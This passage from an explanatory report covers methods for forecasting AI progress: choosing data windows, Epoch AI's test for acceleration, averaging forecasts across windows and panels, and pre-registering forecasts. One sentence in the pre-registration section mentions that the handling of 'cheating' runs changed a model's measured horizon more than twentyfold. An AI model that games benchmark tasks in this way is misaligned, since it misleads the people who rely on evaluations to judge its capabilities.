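All eight results are between 34% and 57% below METR's published 12 hours. They all depend on the same uncertain estimate of the noise, so they are weaker evidence that 12 hours was too long than eight independent results would be. METR could not rule out a true reduction from noise of anywhere from 0% to 60%, and it warned readers not to rely too much on these numbers.

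The adjustment could also lower the estimated growth rate. METR found that noise made little difference to 50% horizons before Opus 4.5, so correcting for it would lower the newest points and leave the older ones nearly unchanged.

### Epoch AI's test for an acceleration

Epoch AI's April 2026 report is a larger grid, built to test whether AI progress had sped up. Epoch AI used four measures:

- its own capabilities index
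- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index of mathematical ability, built from results on individual questions in several benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code without outside tools

Combining these measures with its four inclusion rules and eight curves gives 128 fits. The curves were a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a fit that could add breakpoints, and five smooth accelerating curves.

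A more flexible curve can fit old data better by matching the errors in the data, so Epoch AI compared the curves with held-out tests. It fitted each curve to the data up to some date, measured how well the curve predicted later results, then added one more observation and repeated the test. The six invented readings show how this works when each curve predicts only the next reading.

| Readings used | Actual next reading | Line's forecast | Quadratic's forecast |
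|---|---|---|---|
| Years 0–2 | 3 | 4.3 | 6.0 |
| Years 0–3 | 4 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Years 0–4 | 6 | 5.2 | 4.2 |

The usual score is the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared error. The line scores 0.94 and the quadratic 2.07. The quadratic always matches the readings it was fitted to at least as well as the line does, but here it follows the errors in those readings and predicts badly. The true trend in this example is a straight line, so choosing the curve with the lower held-out error gives the right result.

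Epoch AI calculated errors for the next observation and for all observations within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It chose six months as its main measure in advance, as a compromise between testing real forecasts and having enough later data to test them on. If it hadn't chosen in advance, it could have compared the curves on all five measures and reported the one that favoured an acceleration.

Epoch AI checked how stable each winning curve's rank was by repeating the ranking with observations left out one at a time. For data converted to daily values, it left out consecutive blocks of 10%. A rival curve joined the "best-performing" set if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these repeats. In a series of 20 observations or fewer, each omission is at least 5% of the repeats, so a rival needed to win only once. The rule is cautious, though Epoch AI described it as an approximate technique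 and not a formal test.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved roughly two to three times as fast. For any one measure, several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate.

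On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. Developers may have neglected this kind of task, since Epoch AI notes that recent training has not focused on working with few attempts and no tools. But WeirdML V2 had only about a year of results from before reasoning models. In the earlier example with three records a year, the standard error of a one-year window was as large as the change in growth, so this result is weak evidence against a general acceleration.

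### What Epoch AI left out

Epoch AI varied the inclusion rule and the curve but not the start date. Its capabilities index began in March 2022, and Epoch measured acceleration against a straight line fitted from 2023 onwards. If growth had been unusually slow in 2023, an ordinary pace afterwards could have looked like acceleration.

Earlier data suggest that this isn't the main explanation. METR's time horizon rose from about 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, doubling about every 220 days over four years. From 2024, METR found a much shorter doubling time of 89 days. On Epoch's index, Ho and colleagues also found slower growth when they included results from before 2023. These early measurements are less reliable, but they don't suggest that a longer window would remove the acceleration. The maths index and WeirdML V2 can't be checked this way.

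The choice of curves also favoured acceleration over slowdown. Epoch AI allowed its five smooth curves only to speed up. The separate lines and the breakpoints could have captured a sudden slowdown, but none of the eight curves could level off gradually. That is reasonable for a test of whether progress has sped up, but it means that the report cannot settle the dispute over S-curves, and that a gently slowing curve might have predicted WeirdML V2 better than the straight line did.

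The winning fit gives reasoning models their own line, which nobody forecasting in June 2024 would have known to do. The held-out tests for the capabilities index begin that month, but OpenAI didn't release the first reasoning models until September. Held-out tests prevent analysts from using later data to set a curve's constants, but analysts can still use that data to decide which curves to test. The comparison is therefore better evidence that progress changed than that a forecaster could have predicted the change.

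### Choosing what goes into the grid

An author can still cherry-pick by choosing which options to include. In the small grid above, leaving out quadratics narrows the range of forecasts from 10.2–31.0 to 10.2–11.4. Steegen et al. accept that building a grid requires subjective judgement, but they argue that showing only one of several reasonable results is much more misleading. The list of options is public, so a critic who thinks a start date is missing can add it and show what changes. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest that researchers could commit to the whole grid in advance.

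An author can also include too many options. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, warn that results from poor options can hide those from good ones. Suppose an analysis involves five choices with two options each, and one option is clearly better every time. Only 1 of the 32 combinations, or 3%, uses the better option throughout. With three options each, the share falls to 0.4%. In both cases, the median result across all combinations mostly reflects bad analyses.

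A real example comes from research on teenagers' well-being and digital technology. The researchers had a 25-item questionnaire with a reliability of about 0.80, on a scale where 1 means no random error. They also included more than 15,000 shortened versions, some with only one item and an expected reliability of about 0.14. Noisier measures usually make a real effect look smaller, so the shortened versions were not equal alternatives to the full questionnaire.

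Del Giudice and Gangestad therefore sort choices by whether there is good reason to think the options are equivalent, good reason to think one is better, or too little knowledge to tell. Only results from equivalent options should be summarized together. If one option is better, the analyst should use it. If too little is known to tell, the grid of results is exploratory.

A growth forecast that keeps METR's known fitting mistake is clearly worse than one that corrects it, so the two should not count equally. Whether to start in 2023 or 2024 is usually uncertain, because each date is right under a different account of what happened. Forecasters will often face this kind of uncertainty. In *Multicurious*, a guide to these methods, Short et al. (2026) observe that researchers can often defend their choices but rarely have a strong theoretical reason for them.

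### Cells are not votes

The cells of a grid share most of their data, so they also share its errors. All 11 forecasts in the small grid are above the true value of 10 because they all use the year 5 reading, which is one doubling too high. Counting each cell as separate evidence would therefore overstate the support for a forecast above 10.

For straight lines, it is possible to calculate how much two windows overlap in what they tell us. Suppose growth is constant and the errors are independent. Let b be the slope from a window of length L, and bₛ the slope from a shorter window of length Lₛ inside it. Their covariance equals the variance of b, so with evenly spaced points their correlation is

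(Lₛ/L)^(3/2).

The slopes fitted to a six-year window and to a five-year window inside it have a correlation of 0.76. A forecaster who tries start dates a few months apart will therefore get many similar slopes, and their agreement is weak evidence that any of them is right.

The range of forecasts in a grid shows how much the analyst's choices matter, but it is not a confidence interval, so the forecaster still has to report the chance error within each cell. The six straight-line forecasts for year 10 run from 10.2 to 11.4, which excludes the true value. The 95% interval around the single line from year 0 runs from 8.5 to 13.9.

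The overlap also makes it possible to test whether two windows differ by more than chance. The variance of the gap between their slopes is

Var(bₛ − b) = Var(bₛ) − Var(b).

In the invented data, the slope is 1.11 doublings a year when the window starts at year 0 and 1.50 when it starts at year 3. The gap is 0.39, with a standard error of 0.35, so it is no evidence that growth changed. This test works only if the forecaster chose the shorter window before looking at the data. For a whole grid of windows, the forecaster can simulate series with constant growth to account for both the overlap between windows and the search across them.

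Agreement between measures has the same weakness. The three measures that showed an acceleration in Epoch AI's analysis concentrate on programming and maths, where computers can easily check answers, making both subjects natural targets for training. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. One good measure of other work could add much more evidence on that question than three more benchmarks of programming and maths.

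### Few periods to test on

Held-out tests need later data, and AI data series are short. The next table shows how many complete six-month periods there are between Epoch AI's first test and its report of 16 April 2026.

| Measure | First tests begin | Complete six-month periods | Acceleration found |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | January 2024 | 4 | Yes |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | June 2024 | 3 | Yes |
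| Maths index | September 2024 | 3 | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | January 2025 | 2 | No |

Epoch AI moved its window forward one observation at a time, which gave it many more tests, but most of them overlapped. They also covered only one change in how developers train models, the arrival of reasoning models. A curve that forecast well through that change might still do badly at the next one. Repeating the analysis with one observation left out can't reveal this weakness, because every repeat still covers the same change.

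METR was in a better position when it compared success curves, because it could hold out about 80 task families in turn. Analysts can write more tasks, but they have to wait for more years of growth. Until then, a short held-out record is better evidence than a close fit to old data, as long as the forecaster reports how many separate periods it covers. The record supports forecasts about as far ahead as the ones tested. Epoch AI's longest test was 12 months, so its rankings are little help in deciding which curve to trust for 2030.

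## Combining windows and combining forecasters

A sensitivity grid shows how much a forecast depends on the window, but someone planning for 2028 usually needs a single forecast. Many forecasters produce one by aggregation, which means combining several forecasts, usually by taking their mean or median. One forecaster can combine the results from several windows, or an organiser can combine several people's forecasts. Both methods reduce the errors that differ between forecasts, but not those that all the forecasts share.

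### The error of an average

Suppose n forecasters each predict a date, and forecaster i is wrong by b + eᵢ months. The shared bias b is the same for everyone. The individual errors eᵢ average zero over many forecasts and have a standard deviation of σ, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n². Adding the squared bias gives the expected squared error of the average forecast:

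b² + σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.

The square root of this is the typical error. The table uses a shared bias of 2 months and an individual spread of 3 months.

| Number of forecasters | Typical error if ρ = 0 | Typical error if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |
| 5 | 2.4 months | 3.1 months |
| 20 | 2.1 months | 3.0 months |
| Unlimited | 2.0 months | 2.9 months |

Combining twenty forecasters with independent errors reduces the typical error to 2.1 months, nearly all of which is shared bias. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, combining them reduces the typical error only to about 3.0 months, and adding thousands more forecasters would barely help. Twenty forecasters with that correlation reduce the individual errors about as much as two independent forecasters would.

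The choice of window can affect any of these terms. If forecasters choose start dates for their own reasons and the choices scatter around a good one, averaging the forecasts mostly cancels the resulting errors. If everyone starts in 2019 because the best-known chart does, and growth sped up in 2024, everyone's start date is too early, and the shared error stays in the average as part of b. Even forecasters with different start dates use data on the same latest models, so one reading that is too high moves all their forecasts together and raises ρ.

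Correlated errors also make a panel look better informed than it is, because its forecasts agree more closely while their average becomes less accurate. The forecasts scatter around their average with a variance of about σ²(1 − ρ). In the example, raising ρ from 0 to 0.5 reduces the scatter from 3 months to 2.1, while the typical error of the average rises from 2.1 months to 3.0.

### Averaging over windows

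Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, proposed fitting one model to many windows of data and taking the mean of the forecasts. Every window ends at the latest reading. The forecaster chooses a minimum window length, then moves the start date back step by step until the window covers all the data. With this method, the forecaster doesn't need to know when growth changed, or whether it did.

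Every window includes the latest readings, but only the longest includes the oldest. The average therefore gives the most weight to recent data and gradually less to older data, whereas a single start date gives no weight to anything before it.

Averaging forecasts from different windows can still go wrong, as the six invented readings used earlier show. Straight lines starting in years 0, 1, 2 and 3 forecast 11.2, 11.1, 10.5 and 13.3 for year 10, when the true value is 10. Their mean is 11.5, which is worse than three of the four forecasts. All four windows include the year 5 reading, which is too high. If that reading had been correct, the mean would have been 9.4.

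Trends fitted from METR's three start dates reach a working-month horizon of 167 hours in July 2028, September 2027 and February 2027, which average to October 2027. This is a reasonable compromise between the start dates, but all three calculations begin from Claude Opus 4.5's measured horizon of 320 minutes. If its true horizon was 170 minutes, the bottom of METR's interval, the average date would be about four months too early. Averaging over start dates corrects neither that error nor any error from assuming that growth stays exponential.

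The forecaster also has to choose between averaging the horizons and averaging their logarithms. The same three growth rates give horizons of about 80, 310 and 2,150 hours by the end of 2027. The ordinary mean is about 850 hours, most of which comes from the fastest rate. Averaging the logarithms and converting back to hours gives about 380. This second method suits a quantity whose errors grow in proportion to its size.

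For growth rates, averaging a long and a short window gives some protection against choosing the wrong one. The next table shows the typical error of the estimated growth rate, in doublings a year, for the earlier example with three releases a year, a scatter of half a doubling and a possible change in growth two years before the end of the data.

| True growth rate | Eight-year window | Two-year window | Mean of the two |
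|---|---|---|---|
| 1 throughout | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Rises from 1 to 1.2 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Rises from 1 to 2 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.46 |

The mean is never the best of the three estimates here, but its worst error is about half that of the long window. A forecaster who knew that growth had doubled would use the two-year window, but one who only suspected a doubling might reasonably use the mean, which has a somewhat larger error in that case and a smaller one in the other two cases.

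### What the theory predicts

Pesaran and Pick, in *Forecast Combination Across Estimation Windows*, worked out the gains for a simple kind of growth. In their model, a quantity changes each period by a fixed average amount plus noise, and at some point the average amount jumps. To forecast the next change, the forecaster takes the mean of the changes in the window. If the window holds w readings, of which the last s came after a jump of size Δ, the forecast has a bias of

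Δ(w − s)/w

whenever w is larger than s, and no bias otherwise. Averaging over windows lowers the bias compared with the longest window, because the shorter windows contain less old data.

The effect on variance is less favourable because the windows overlap. In this model, the errors from two windows have a correlation equal to the square root of the ratio of the shorter length to the longer. For windows of 50 and 100 readings, the correlation is 0.71, so adding more windows soon stops helping.

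The next table applies their formulas to 100 readings with a jump ten readings before the end. It gives the expected squared error of the next forecast in units of the noise variance. Each figure includes 1.00 for the unpredictable noise in the next reading. The average uses every window from 10 to 100 readings.

| Size of jump (standard deviations of noise) | All 100 readings | Average over windows | Last 10 readings |
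|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.10 |
| 0.2 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.10 |
| 0.4 | 1.14 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 0.75 | 1.47 | 1.33 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.82 | 1.57 | 1.10 |

If growth never changed, averaging loses almost no accuracy. After a large jump, it is much better than using all the data, but still far worse than using only the last ten readings.

That last column assumes the forecaster knows exactly when the jump happened. Pesaran and Pick also simulated 10,000 series in which a program estimated the date from the data and then used only the later readings. Averaging was more accurate than this for jumps of up to 0.75 standard deviations, and less accurate for a jump of one standard deviation. Errors in estimating the date reversed the result at 0.75, where using only the later readings would be more accurate if the date were known.

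### Tests on stock markets

Pesaran and Pick then tried the method on weekly returns from futures contracts on 20 stock-market indices, with data up to November 2008. Their main version averaged forecasts from ten windows of 15 to 156 weeks. Its typical error was about 3% lower than that of forecasts using only data after the last detected break, and the improvement was statistically significant for 8 of the 20 indices. No rival method was significantly more accurate than the averaged forecast for any index.

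They also tested a single 85-week window, since ten windows averaging 85 weeks in length might do well only because 85 weeks is a good length. The single window's error was within 0.1% of the error from averaging over the ten windows, so the benefit of averaging was mostly that the forecaster did not have to find a good length. The single 15-week window did worse, and averaging was significantly more accurate than that window for half of the indices.

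Weekly stock returns are a hard test because they are mostly noise, which keeps the differences between methods small. An investor can check each forecast a week later, whereas a forecast of AI capability in 2028 extends the estimated growth rate over many months, so any error in that rate accumulates. Pesaran and Pick also assume that growth does not change again during the forecast period, which is a mild assumption for a single week but a strong one for two years of AI progress.

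### When to select a window

Pesaran and Timmermann compared averaging with ways of selecting one window. One of these, cross-validation, tests each possible start date on the held-out last quarter of the data and keeps the date with the smallest error. Another estimates the date of the last break and discards all earlier data.

They simulated 5,000 series for each of several kinds of change. In the cases below, each series has 100 readings, and one variable's effect on another rises from 1 to 1.5 (a small change) or from 1 to 2 (a large one). The figures are squared errors relative to those from using all the data, so a figure below 1 is an improvement.

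| Change | Average over windows | Window chosen by cross-validation | Data after estimated break |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| Small, after 50 readings | 0.825 | 0.833 | 0.862 |
| Large, after 50 readings | 0.546 | 0.493 | 0.487 |
| Small, after 75 readings | 0.791 | 0.828 | 0.863 |
| Large, after 75 readings | 0.563 | 0.559 | 0.400 |

Averaging works best for small changes, which are hard to date. A program can usually find a large change, and the old data in the longer windows then make the averaged forecast worse. Discarding the older data helps most when the change is both large and late, giving an error about 30% lower than averaging does.

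Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013), in *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change*, compared averaging over all possible windows with several alternatives on simulated series and many British and American economic series. Here too, no method was best throughout. Watching for a break and then adjusting the forecast brought only small improvements, so they preferred methods that do not depend on detecting a break.

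Li, Lyu and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting*, automatically select the longest window that is still consistent with recent data. They check whether the estimate from a long window does much worse on each recent stretch than an estimate made from that stretch alone. They set the threshold for "much worse" by resampling the recent data many times. The method generally did better than fixed windows and full histories, though not in every scenario, and it reacted faster to the 2008 financial crisis and Covid-19.

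AI forecasters would struggle to use these methods because they have so few data points. Li and colleagues suggest trying windows in steps of five observations at the short end, but METR's January 2026 data have only 11 record-setting models since 2023, so two or three steps would use up the series. If cross-validation set aside a quarter of those models, it would test every start date on about three.

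Automatic selection doesn't remove every choice either. In *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities*, Djogbenou (2026) picks the window that minimizes an estimate of the forecast error, but the forecaster must first choose a longer "pilot" window to make that estimate. The method has so far been tested only in simulations, where it reduced errors substantially.

Whether to average over start dates or select one depends on how strong the evidence is for the 2024 change. Epoch AI's intervals for the size and date of the change were both wide, so averaging is easier to defend than picking the best-fitting start date. The case for a recent window gets stronger as more models appear after the change.

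### How much data people see

Many forecasters judge a chart by eye, or adjust a fitted curve by judgement. In *When does more mean worse?*, Theocharis and Harvey (2019) ran two experiments on how the length of a data series affects such forecasts. People's errors fell as the series grew from 5 points to 20 and then 40, but also as it shrank from 5 to 2 and then 1.

Theocharis and Harvey think people use different strategies for short and long series. With one or two points, people rely on a simple rule, such as repeating the last value. With 20 or 40, they can find a pattern and extend it. About five points are too few to find the pattern reliably, but enough to make the simple rule work badly.

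AI charts often fall in this range. METR's January data contain only four record-setting models from 2025, so a forecaster judging a chart that starts that year has about as many points as produced the largest errors in the experiments. Those experiments used series with various patterns and levels of noise, not AI benchmarks, and a forecaster who knows the field has information that a chart does not contain. Even so, the results are a reason to fit a curve to a short window rather than judge it by eye.

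People also make some errors in the same direction. *The influence of graphical format on judgmental forecasting accuracy* (Theocharis, Smith and Harvey, 2018) lists trend damping among the known biases of judgement. Someone who damps a trend expects it to continue, but less steeply than the data imply. If most members of a panel do this when forecasting a growing quantity, their average will be too low, however many people take part. The paper also lists a tendency to forecast desirable quantities too high, so a panel that hopes for fast AI progress could err the other way.

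### Forecasting panels on AI

The record of AI forecasting panels begins with a few public contests. In 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well AI systems would score on four benchmarks by the end of June 2022, and published the results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its participants were subject experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. In 2026, the institute asked an expert panel about more recent benchmarks.

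| Panel | Question | Central forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, 2021 | MATH (competition mathematics), June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Steinhardt, 2021 | MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Steinhardt, 2021 | Recognising actions in videos, June 2022 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Steinhardt, 2021 | Recognising deliberately altered images, June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% |
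| Tournament, 2022 | Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2030 (experts), 2035 (superforecasters) | 2025 |
| Institute's panel, 2026 | Best METR horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May |
| Institute's panel, 2026 | LiveCodeBench Pro Hard (very hard programming problems) | 14% | 33% |

On 8 May the time-horizon forecast could still prove right, but only if the time horizon grew by no more than 18 minutes in almost eight months. At METR's post-2023 doubling time of 131 days, that growth would take less than three weeks.

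Most of these forecasts were too low or too late, and the largest errors were all in that direction. The altered-image benchmark is an exception. In the AI 2025 Forecasting Survey, which collected predictions for the end of 2025, some median forecasts for benchmarks were also too high, but the leading AI companies earned considerably more than the median respondent expected. Panels have therefore tended to underestimate AI progress in mathematics and programming, but not on every benchmark.

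The table is also weaker evidence of a lasting bias than its number of rows suggests. Better language models raised scores on both MATH and MMLU, so those two errors partly share a cause. People are more likely to remember and repeat a spectacular miss than a forecast that was about right.

### Common data or common caution

Forecasters could share an error because they share data. Suppose the institute's experts had started from a horizon of 42 minutes at 80% success, the figure a METR researcher gave for what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The next table extends that horizon to the end of 2026 using METR's three doubling times. Those doubling times are for 50% success, but Kwa and colleagues found nearly the same growth rate at 80%.

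| Start date of the window | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 2.9 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 5.9 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 16 hours |

The panel's median of 3.4 hours corresponds to a doubling time of about 176 days, which falls between the doubling times from the 2019 and 2023 windows. Experts who trusted the longest window would have given about that answer without being cautious. Experts who preferred the 2024 window but expected growth to slow could also have given it. The median alone doesn't show which explanation is right. The 176-day figure is also approximate because METR corrected its horizons in March 2026.

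The MATH forecast is a clearer case because forecasters had almost no history from which to choose a window. Researchers had introduced the benchmark only months before Steinhardt's contest, when the best score was about 7%. A badly chosen start date therefore can't explain why the forecast was 38 percentage points too low. Forecasters may have been too cautious, or had no way to foresee that training on more mathematical text would help so much.

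Central banks offer a comparison from outside AI. In *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns*, Pesaran and Smith (2024) recount the Bank of England's February 2022 forecast that inflation would be 5.5% in the first quarter of 2023, when it was actually 10.2%. Other central banks made similar errors, although each had its own staff and models. They all faced the same unusual shocks after a long calm period.

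The Bank had also relied on a recent window. In May 2023, the chair of a parliamentary committee asked the Bank's chief economist, Huw Pill, why a bank more than 300 years old looked at only the last 30 years to judge the risks to inflation. Pill replied that monetary policy had worked differently before then. This is a good reason for a short window, but as Pesaran and Smith note, the 30 years up to 2019 were also free of large shocks like Covid-19 and the effects of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. If other forecasters choose a short window for the same reason, they will leave out the same evidence, and the average of their forecasts will omit it too.

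Incentives can add to a shared bias. Pesaran and Smith observe that the Bank's inflation forecasts for two years ahead are always close to its 2% target, and that the Bank could damage its credibility by admitting it might miss the target. An AI expert may similarly hesitate to publish a forecast that sounds extreme, even if it follows from a trend they accept.

No study appears to isolate the effect of aggregation on window choice in AI forecasting. The tests of window averaging use statistical models rather than panels of people. The experiments on series length measure individual judgement, and published panel results do not show which window each person used. We know from the formula that averaging cancels unrelated window choices, but nobody seems to have measured how unrelated forecasters' choices are.

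### Getting different windows into a panel

An organiser can start by asking forecasters to state the window, inclusion rule and type of curve behind each forecast. Forecasters who used no explicit window can say so. If the median forecast differs greatly between people whose windows start in 2019 and people whose windows start in 2024, much of the disagreement is about whether growth changed.

When forecasters state their windows, readers can also see when many forecasts are near-copies. Suppose 18 of 20 forecasters use METR's 2019 start date and expect a 167-hour horizon in July 2028, while the other two start in 2024 and expect it in February 2027. The median is July 2028 and the mean is about May 2028. Averaging within each window and then weighting the two windows equally gives about October or November 2027. Equal weighting isn't automatically better, because the 18 may have good reasons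 for their choice. But if they just copied the same chart, they should not count as 18 separate judgements about when the data should begin.

The organiser could instead assign windows at random, with one group seeing data starting in 2019, another in 2023 and a third in 2024. This would stop one popular chart from setting everyone's start date. It would also provide the missing experiment. Differences between the groups' forecasts would show how much the displayed window affects them, and later results would show whether the combined forecast was more accurate than each group's own.

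Random assignment means that some people will work from a poor window. Theocharis and Harvey's results suggest that a group shown only about five points could do especially badly. The organiser can reduce this risk by showing fitted growth rates and their intervals beside each chart, or by letting people see all the data once they have recorded a first forecast. In her earlier thesis, Theochari (2013) also found that changing the length, scale or format of a displayed series could improve forecasts, so organisers should test a display before using it in a large survey.

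Forecasters should also write down their reasons before any discussion. If a respected forecaster argues for a 2024 start date, others may adopt it. Their errors then become more correlated, and the panel appears more certain. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked people for individual forecasts before they worked in teams. Comparing first and final forecasts, with the reasons for each, helps an organiser see whether people changed their minds because of new evidence or moved towards the group.

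Combining windows and forecasters does not correct errors in the measurements. If every group uses METR's horizons, a fault in METR's tasks will affect all of them, so a panel benefits from including people who work with other measures. It also has to give their forecasts weight. The Bank of England introduced additional models to challenge its main forecast and routinely showed the results to its policy committee. Some members found them helpful, but by 2018 the Bank had not made them part of its forecasting process. A panel can avoid sidelining such forecasts by deciding how to weight unusual windows and measures before the forecasts arrive.

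## Fixing the data window in advance

A single forecaster can also pre-register a forecast by publishing the rule for selecting data and the analysis before the data that will test them exist. Later results then can't influence the start date.

### What a registration has to settle

A forecaster who promises only to "extend METR's trend to 2028" could still choose among 96 possible fits, using Epoch AI's rules and curves and three start dates. A useful registration specifies one main forecast and how it will be scored.

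The inclusion rule has to work for models that haven't been released yet. The "gpt" rule that O'Neill and colleagues used would not have been a good one even if they had registered it, and it would stop working if OpenAI changed its naming. A rule based on what a model achieved, such as setting a record, lasts longer.

The registration also needs a rule for invalid runs, since the treatment of cheating changed GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon more than twentyfold.

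Benchmark revisions are harder to plan for. Seven AI systems have horizons on both METR's older task suite and the enlarged one. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, used them to fit

log₂(new horizon) = α + β · log₂(old horizon).

If β were 1, the revision would have multiplied every horizon by the same factor and left the doubling time unchanged. Costa found a β of 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390, so the same models appear to improve about 21% faster on the enlarged suite. A doubling time of 165 days on the older suite becomes 137 days, close to the 131 days that METR measured. A registered forecast of 165 days would therefore look too slow on the new suite even if the pace of AI progress had not changed.

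Seven systems are too few to measure β well. Costa estimates that it would take about 31 shared systems to detect a β that differs from 1 by 10%. Forecasters should therefore register the conversion formula and the minimum number of shared systems in advance, and cancel the forecast if there are fewer.

Finally, the forecaster should publish the code and a cryptographic hash of the data file, a short string that changes if anyone edits the file. The registration should also go on a public list with the forecaster's other registrations. Otherwise a forecaster could register ten forecasts and later mention only the one that came true.

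### Two complete examples

The next table shows one registration for the Epoch Capabilities Index and one for training compute. Each includes a rival forecast, because "the trend continued" means little without an alternative to compare it with. The growth rates come from Epoch AI's published trends, and the other terms are illustrative.

| Item | Epoch Capabilities Index | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
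| Registration date | 1 December 2026 | 1 December 2026 |
| Data and version | Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026 | Epoch AI's model database, copied on 30 November 2026 |
| Start date | 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models | 1 January 2020 |
| Models that count | Record-setting reasoning models (13) | The five largest language models at any given time |
| Invalid results | Accept Epoch AI's corrections up to the scoring date; remove nothing by hand | Count all training of the final model but no failed runs; ignore estimates inferred from benchmark scores |
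| Curve | Straight line, 14 points a year | Exponential, 5x a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Rival | 8.3 points a year from 1 September 2026 | 2.5x a year from Grok 4 |
| Scoring date | 30 June 2028 | 31 December 2028 |
| Forecast and rival | 190 and 180 | 1.4 × 10²⁹ and 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Score | Whichever forecast is closer to the best score so far; undecided if that score's 90% interval includes 185 | Whichever forecast is closer, on a log scale, to the largest run so far; undecided within a factor of 3 of 4 × 10²⁸ |
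| If the source revises its data | Refit the line to the revised scores of the same 13 models; report the original forecast too | Multiply both forecasts by any change in Grok 4's estimate |
| If the measure saturates or values are missing | If the strongest models have too few usable benchmark scores, wait six months, then record "unresolved" | Count a low result only if Epoch AI has estimates for the largest 2028 models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI |
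| Updates | Each January and July, by a fixed rule | Each January, using the latest four years of data |

The rival rate for the index is Epoch AI's estimate for the period before April 2024. The rival rate for compute is the recent growth rate of the total computing power of AI chips sold.

The scoring dates are late enough to allow for measurement error. If a reading matches one forecast exactly, its error bar should not reach the halfway point to the other. Epoch AI's interval for GPT-4 extends about 4.7 points each way, and by June 2028 the halfway point will be 5.2 points from each forecast. For compute, even a "confident" estimate can be wrong by a factor of 3, so the two forecasts must differ by a factor of more than 9, which they won't until the second half of 2028.

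The index example scores the best model available on the day. If it instead compared the latest record with the line's value on that model's release date, the forecast would still look accurate after a complete halt in progress, because no new record would contradict it. Scoring the best model available has a small drawback, because at the past rate of about one record every seven weeks, the best score is on average about a point behind the line.

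The compute forecast may never be settled. In Costa's sample of 62 systems, 19 of the 27 closed models had no compute estimate, including every closed model from 2026. A single disclosed run could confirm the forecast if it were large enough, but a low maximum among the known values could not refute it, because a larger run might have been kept secret. A forecaster should therefore register a second forecast for something easier to observe, such as the computing power of the largest AI data centre.

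### Heart trials before and after registration

It is unclear whether anyone has compared registered AI trend forecasts with unregistered ones. Most of the evidence on registration comes from other fields, where the practice is older.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded each one at more than $500,000 a year. Researchers publish most trials of that size, so unpublished failures were unlikely to distort the comparison much.

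| | Published before 2000 | Published from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the main outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| Significant harm on the main outcome | 1 | 1 |

A heart trial measures many things, such as blood pressure, artery width, heart attacks and deaths. Before trials were registered, researchers could choose the main outcome after seeing the results, and seven of the 30 earlier papers did not specify one. Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the declared main outcome. If researchers had been free to choose the outcome afterwards, almost half of the registered trials might have reported a success, not far below the 57% for the earlier trials.

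This supports the idea that registration prevents selective reporting. But all the trials from 2000 onwards were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of anything else that changed around that year. Kaplan and Irvin checked whether later trials compared treatments with tougher alternatives, but about the same share used a placebo (60% before 2000, 64% from then on). However, approvals of new heart drugs had been falling since about 1998, so later trials may have tested less effective treatments.

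In Kaplan and Irvin's table, 18 of the 25 registered trials first received funding before 2000, the year the registry opened. Researchers must therefore have registered those 18 after work had begun.

A forecaster can choose among several defensible start dates much as a trial team can choose among several outcomes, so registering the choice in advance probably helps with trend forecasts for the same reason it helps with trials. The effect is probably smaller, because a trial team normally registers before it knows which outcomes improved, whereas a forecaster has already seen nearly the whole series. Registration therefore removes less of the forecaster's freedom to choose a start date that gives a preferred result.

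### Registration without a detailed plan

For *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) collected 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in economics, published in 15 leading journals between 2018 and 2021. They looked for signs of publication bias and of p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result.

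They found no evidence that registration alone reduced either problem. When researchers had also written a pre-analysis plan, which specifies the statistical analysis in advance, the results were consistent with less of both problems. Researchers chose whether to write a plan, so part of the difference may arise because careful researchers write plans and also avoid p-hacking.

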